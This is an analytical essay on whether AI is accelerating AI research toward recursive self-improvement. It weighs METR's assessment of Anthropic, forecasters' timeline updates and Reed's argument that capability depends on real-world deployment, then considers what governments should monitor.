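They think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it mainly in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to verify. It could still spread, for instance if a system trying only to raise a benchmark score discovered a way to learn from very few examples, which would help in nearly every domain.

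AI may also be better at some parts of AI research than others. The parts it could not improve would then become bottlenecks, so progress would speed up briefly, then slow down until AI learned to improve those parts too.

This is close to what Lambert expects. The speed of training a model on a cluster of chips is easy to measure, so he thinks AI will be superhuman at that kind of engineering within a few years. He also finds it reasonable to predict that AI will automate much of pretraining research in two or three years, at least for choosing data and designs for the current class of models. He does not think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature".

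Lambert has good reason to expect a limit on the engineering gains, because a chip already running at half its maximum speed can only get twice as fast. But cheap, fast experiments also make it easier to look for entirely different methods of learning. His conclusion therefore depends on AI being much worse at having and judging new ideas than at carrying them out. Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote two papers that were rejected, which supports this assumption, though newer models may do better.

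### How much research AI already does

In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code it merged. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR infers that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Kwa (2026) adds that others at METR disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about AI that can develop its own successor without people.

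The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, a share that Tadepalli considers too high. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

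The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's team saw that evidence, but outsiders have to trust the team's judgement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

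If the pace of AI progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

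Cotra says that naively extrapolating these figures leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's measure relies heavily on tasks with clear answers. One would expect a doubling on those tasks even if the acceleration were narrow, so it is poor evidence of how well AI can negotiate or run a hospital. The doubling also does not prove that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that fast progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before any acceleration is visible.

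METR's assessment changed the minds of the *AI 2027* forecasters. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later raised to 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in their forecasts. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

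They define this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The definition does not require the system to be good at anything except AI research. The change of view is also large, given that it rests mainly on a partly secret report about one company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the acceleration should not have surprised anyone. He concedes that one could argue from the released models alone that progress was steady apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but the unreleased models make that hard to believe. This helps explain why Naam, writing in September, saw no sign of a runaway acceleration. Naam's argument about the strength of the loop does not depend on that observation, but it would need a fresh calculation with the newer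 data.

Patel, whose work Reed draws on, has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful than they look because they lack basic learning abilities. Patel (2026) still holds that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, but now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Reed's argument, step by step

Reed begins his case against this route with the need for practice. He points out that models can beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are not close to being able to practise law, and that they can still lose at tic-tac-toe. He adds that an engineer at Mechanize, which supplies RL environments, typically spends a week on an environment that fixes a single failure in a leading model.

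This describes present models fairly well. The agents in Xi and colleagues' experiments improved far more in the setting where they trained than in others, though more varied training also helped with unfamiliar work. But it describes the learning methods of 2026, which automated researchers would be trying to replace.

He guesses that if the internet had never existed, companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human work to make AI as good at programming as it is now. He thinks most work outside software lacks that kind of practice material today. Training on text about such work is like teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.

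Reed is right that the records are missing, but companies can pay people to create some of them. Practice in accounting cost $68 million in the earlier illustration, and AI could reduce that by building the copies of software and drafting the tasks. Reed accepts that companies could recreate parts of the economy, but says this would take time and a lot of money. That objection is more convincing for the job of a military general or a chief executive than for accounting.

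Automated researchers might instead make models learn far more from each example. Reed's reply that there are no examples to learn from holds only when nothing relevant exists. A new diplomat who has never negotiated a treaty has still bargained over rent, read about treaties and watched colleagues at work.

Suppose an AI negotiator needs 10,000 practice negotiations, each lasting a week. A thousand copies could finish in ten weeks, but only if the company found a thousand opponents every week. If the AI needed just ten negotiations, one copy could finish in the same ten weeks with one opponent at a time. The AI would still need real practice, but getting it would hardly slow the company down.

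Simulated opponents might remove even that requirement, but Reed doubts that anyone could tell whether a simulation was teaching the right thing. He notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If grading is that unreliable for code, it would be much worse for a simulated presidential campaign. He also describes spending weeks on strategy for Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game, and finding his plans useless after about five minutes.

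His other objection, about information that does not exist until people act, draws loosely on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Both objections are strong for elections, wars and new products, where the result depends on what other people choose. They are weaker in engineering, where known physical laws let a simulator predict a great deal. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone because a computer could simulate the game perfectly.

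None of this would matter much if automated researchers developed a system that could learn almost any job within days. Reed replies that they would lack real problems to test it on, but this is the weakest step in the argument. Researchers already have software, mathematics, games and many kinds of historical records, and they can keep whole domains out of training to use as tests. If a method developed without any insurance data learned quickly from an insurer's old claims, researchers would have good reason to think it could learn other office jobs.

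Nobody has demonstrated such a learner, but *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* points out that researchers have kept overcoming obstacles, from recognising photographs to playing Go, and that nobody knows how many remain. This is a good reason not to rule the learner out, but it does not show that researchers could develop one in isolation, since AlphaGo's training began with thousands of games between people.

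Even if Reed is right that ability must come from deployment, progress could be fast. A single model working in thousands of firms could gather more experience in a month than a person does in a career, provided that the customers let its developer use the data. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop of this kind, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more data and compute. Reed's argument is therefore much stronger against the idea of a system that is superhuman at everything before deployment than against the idea of one that starts deployment as a very fast learner.

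### What to watch and regulate

People who expect progress to come from one general system want governments to watch how AI companies use their own models, since the decisive advances could happen before any release. Anthropic has a policy threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when its capabilities advance at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

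METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Companies and their reviewers can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, which is a strong reason to give outsiders the data. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report.

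Reed thinks the growing attention to internal use may be misplaced. If ability comes from deployment, governments should watch which industries AI companies enter and whose data they get. Hospitals, manufacturers and armies would then have more bargaining power than they realise, and he says Ukraine is already using its bargaining power. He thinks Europe has little chance of building superintelligence but has valuable data from its science and industry. AI companies might also take over industries one at a time, so he suggests working out in advance when that would be desirable.

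But Reed's own premises give governments a reason to watch the companies' internal work as well. AI can get more practice in software than in any other domain without leaving the data centre, and breaking into computers is largely a software skill. A system that was mediocre at medicine and diplomacy could still become extremely dangerous at hacking. Rules about internal use would therefore be worthwhile even if automated research never produced a general system.

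Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog in September 2026, wonders in his introduction whether the debate matters much in practice. He is agnostic about an explosion but expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon anyway. He writes that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not it "explodes into an actual god in 2027". This is a good reason to prepare for very capable AI without waiting for proof of an explosion. But the date makes a big difference to what governments can do. If they had until 2040, they could try a rule in one industry, see how it worked and revise it. If the change came in 2027, they would have to manage with roughly the laws and staff they have now.
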